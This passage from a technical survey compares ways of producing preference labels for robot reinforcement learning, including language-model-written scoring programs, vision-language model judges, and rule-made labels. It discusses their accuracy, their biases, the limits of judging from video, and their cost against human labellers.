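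Suppose two programs score a pair of clips 52 to 48 in favour of the first, and a third scores it 10 to 90. A majority vote picks the first clip. With PrefCLM's settings, the combined belief is about 84% for the second, because the third program's preference is much stronger. This way of combining scores did better than majority voting in PrefCLM's tests, but it also lets one badly designed program with extreme scores outweigh the others.

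PrefCLM did about as well as scripted labels on most of six walking, running and robot-arm tasks and better on two, using 600 to 5,000 queries per task. Increasing the number of programs from one to three and then to ten improved results, but 20 did no better than ten. The simulated cheetah learned to run on both legs with PrefCLM, but to hop on its back leg with scripted labels.

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains a dedicated model to compare robot videos. The training videos come from scripted controllers that finish a task, stop halfway through its stages or move at random, so the labels follow from how each video was made. The comparisons also include videos from tasks other than the one in the instruction, which forces the model to take the instruction into account. If the instruction is to open a drawer, any video from the drawer task is labeled better than a perfect button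 press, and two button videos are labeled equal.

VLP's labels agreed with the scripted teacher's 93% of the time on pressing a button, 96% on closing a drawer, and 100% on closing a door or a faucet. With one offline learning algorithm, agents trained on VLP's labels pressed the button in 90.1% of trials, compared with 72.6% for agents trained on scripted labels. The 7% of labels that differed evidently did not hurt performance. Liu, Bai and colleagues report that the model also generalises to unseen tasks. People still had to supply a controller for each training task and divide the task into stages.

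Later systems change how the labels are produced or used. PRIMT (2025), cited in Wang and colleagues' work on PrefO2O, combines feedback from several kinds of input with synthetic trajectories. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses such preferences to learn the state scores $\Phi(s)$ for potential-based shaping. This is a cautious use of unreliable labels because wrong scores can only slow learning, but the method still needs another reward to define the task.

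### Pairs that look alike

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, measured how the accuracy of five open vision-language models depends on the pair. They took two frames from a successful demonstration and asked which showed more progress. The models could decline to answer:

| Frames between the two pictures | Declined to answer | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
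| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Out of 100 pairs in the top row, the models would answer about 24 and get nine of those wrong. The bottom rows make the models look slightly better than they are, because some of the harder tasks had no pairs that far apart. All the frames also came from successful demonstrations. An agent in training fails in many ways, and choosing between two failures is harder than ordering the frames of a success.

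Choosing questions by disagreement makes this worse, because it often picks clips that look nearly the same, as Hejna and Sadigh found with human labellers. SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict how likely the vision-language model is to answer, and multiplies that probability by the expected information from an answer. Wu and colleagues tested this on the drawer task with a program that imitated the five models' errors and refusals. The success rate was 14.0% with random questions, 21.0% with questions chosen by expected information alone, 69.7% with those chosen by the chance of an answer alone, and 80.7% with those chosen by the product of the two.

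On six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR succeeded 88.9% of the time and RL-VLM-F 65.1%, with the same vision-language model giving the labels. Better questions explain only part of the gap, since SPEAR also starts training on a reward program that the model writes. PEBBLE averaged 51.4% with scripted labels taken directly from the benchmark's reward. The systems must differ in more than the quality of their labels, so PEBBLE's lower score is not evidence that the model's labels are better than the scripted ones.

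### What a video doesn't show

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also tests how well people can judge these tasks from video. The researchers compared their two raters' completion ratings with the benchmark's own score for the same clips. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the clips in the same order:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
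|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm and objects) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (care robot) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In the Assistax clips, the arm reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool is touching the patient. The benchmark also checks contact force, which no camera records, so the raters were too generous. The result is imprecise (95% interval from 0 to 0.76) because it comes from five tasks.

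The BIRD paper attributes the low figure for HumanoidBench partly to the difficulty of judging speed when a humanoid is flailing. But the benchmark's reward also gives credit for flailing, so where they disagreed, the raters may have been right and the score wrong. Only the Assistax result clearly shows a limit of judging from video.

That limit applies to human labellers as much as to models, however many clips they compare. The remedy is to show the missing quantity, for example as a number on the screen. The BIRD researchers recommend the same for model judges, which can read the number as text.

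When Claude Opus 5 judged the same policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings for poor policies, and slightly closer for middling ones. For good policies, its average error rose to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. If this holds for comparisons too, the model's labels become less accurate as the agent improves. Even so, a search that ranked reward programs only by this judge's ratings beat most of the earlier methods that had access to the benchmark score.

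The judge had also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this when they looked at the clips, and the researchers rendered the affected clips again.

The vision-language baseline RL-VLM-F, which used GPT-4o to give the labels, lost most of its accuracy in the PrefO2O tests with different robots. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its reliance on how plausible a movement looks, but it relied on that in the other tests too, so the drop is weak evidence against labels from models.

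### Rules for a robot in a crowd

Designers can also write rules that answer the comparisons. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, did this for a robot that has to cross a space full of pedestrians. Their program labels 2,000 pairs of 15-step clips:

1. If only one of the clips contains a collision, the other wins, with a label of 0.9 against 0.1.
2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets closer to its goal wins, with 0.7 against 0.3.
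3. In the second case, the program shifts the label by up to about 0.08 towards the clip in which the robot spends less time dangerously close to people.

Suppose neither clip has a collision. In the first, the robot gets one centimetre further but spends the whole clip too close to somebody, while in the second it keeps its distance. The largest possible shift lowers the label from 0.7 to about 0.62, so the first clip is still preferred. The rules are presented as capturing social norms, but they rank an extra centimetre of progress above avoiding any amount of crowding.

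The figures 0.9 and 0.7 also work as weights. As with softened labels, each sets the gap in predicted reward at which the loss is lowest:

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.20,\qquad \log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

Avoiding a collision therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as getting further than the other clip. The designers chose those weights when they chose the labels, without writing them into a reward function.

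In this sense, rule-made labels bring back the hand-written reward. The program in SPLC and the scoring programs in PrefCLM are all scripted teachers, though language models write the PrefCLM programs. Still, like the instructions to Christiano's contractors, ordered rules are easier to check than a weighted sum. They also let a designer put safety first without deciding how many metres of progress a collision is worth, although the label values later set that tradeoff. The first rule passes the crash test from the driving audit because it always ranks a clip of a parked robot above a clip of a crash.

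Chen and colleagues compared their labels with a hand-written reward and with a reward learned from human labels, using three offline learning algorithms and 500 test runs each:

| Learning algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human labels | Rule-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

The first row is a tie, because differences of about one point are within the margin of error for 500 runs. The rule-made labels clearly did better in the other two rows. But the table shows how often the robot reached its goal, and the rules directly reward progress towards the goal and avoiding collisions. The human labellers may have cared about things the table doesn't measure, such as how much room the robot left people, and no pedestrians were asked to rate its behaviour.

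### What the labels cost

Wu and colleagues give timings for the drawer task, up to the point where the agent succeeded 30% of the time. They can be set beside the 4 seconds that Christiano's contractors typically took per answer. The last row assumes that a person would skip as many pairs as the model did:

| Who answers | Questions | Usable labels | Hours | Seconds per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
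| Model, random pairs (RL-VLM-F) | 1,640 | 729 | 13.6 | 67 |
| Model, pairs chosen by SPEAR | 960 | 676 | 9.1 | 49 |
| Person, random pairs | 1,640 | 729 | 1.8 | 9 |

The model took about 30 seconds per question, so a person would have been more than seven times as fast. The person's 1.8 hours would cost about $13 at the US minimum wage. The experiments ran on eight A800 graphics processors. If all eight were busy answering, the model used 109 processor-hours, so it would be cheaper than the person only if each processor cost less than about 12 cents an hour. At a dollar an hour, the model's labels would cost about eight times as much as the person's.

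This is one large model on one laboratory's machines, and a smaller or better-optimised one could be far cheaper. The figure for the person's time also leaves out waiting. At the 38 to 56 seconds of session time per answer in Muslimani and Taylor's user study, 1,640 answers would take 17 to 26 hours, longer than the model needed. A model's main advantage may be that it is available at any hour and can sit idle between questions. Researchers can also run several copies at once.

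Labels from programs are much cheaper. Once PrefCLM's ten programs exist, 5,000 labels cost hardly more than 50. But the programs need exact states, such as the position of the drawer. A simulator provides these directly, while a real robot has to measure them.

On a real robot, labelling may not be the main burden. SPEAR learned to open a drawer with a real arm in about 18,200 steps, using 720 comparisons from a small model on a local workstation. A person could have made those comparisons in 48 minutes. But somebody had to close the drawer by hand after every 50 steps, about 364 times over more than five hours of practice, and that person could have done the labelling as well.

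Models can be consistently wrong, although they avoid the fatigue and shifting standards that can affect human labellers. Wu and colleagues found that, with the original RL-VLM-F prompt, the model often favoured whichever picture came second. They reduced this bias by having the model describe each picture separately before comparing them.

A few human answers can catch some of these errors. In an optional step of PrefCLM, an expert compares 15 pairs and the system keeps only the programs that mostly agree with the expert's answers. This helped most on four-legged walking and opening a drawer, the two tasks that the programs alone had not fully solved. In a later test, ten people commented on how a robot arm fed them, and the language models rewrote the programs to suit each person. Participants were more satisfied with the result than with a version that relied on a single program.

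People could also check a random sample of a model's labels. If they compared 100 of 5,000 pairs themselves and agreed with the model on 85, the estimated agreement rate for the whole set would be 85%, give or take about 7 points. At 4 seconds per answer, this would take about seven minutes, compared with five and a half hours for all 5,000 pairs. The sample should include pairs from late in training, when the model may be least accurate. It should also include pairs about which the model seems sure, because in the BIRD study, human ratings given with low confidence were no less accurate than those given with medium confidence. Checkers who see the same video as the model will miss the same things.
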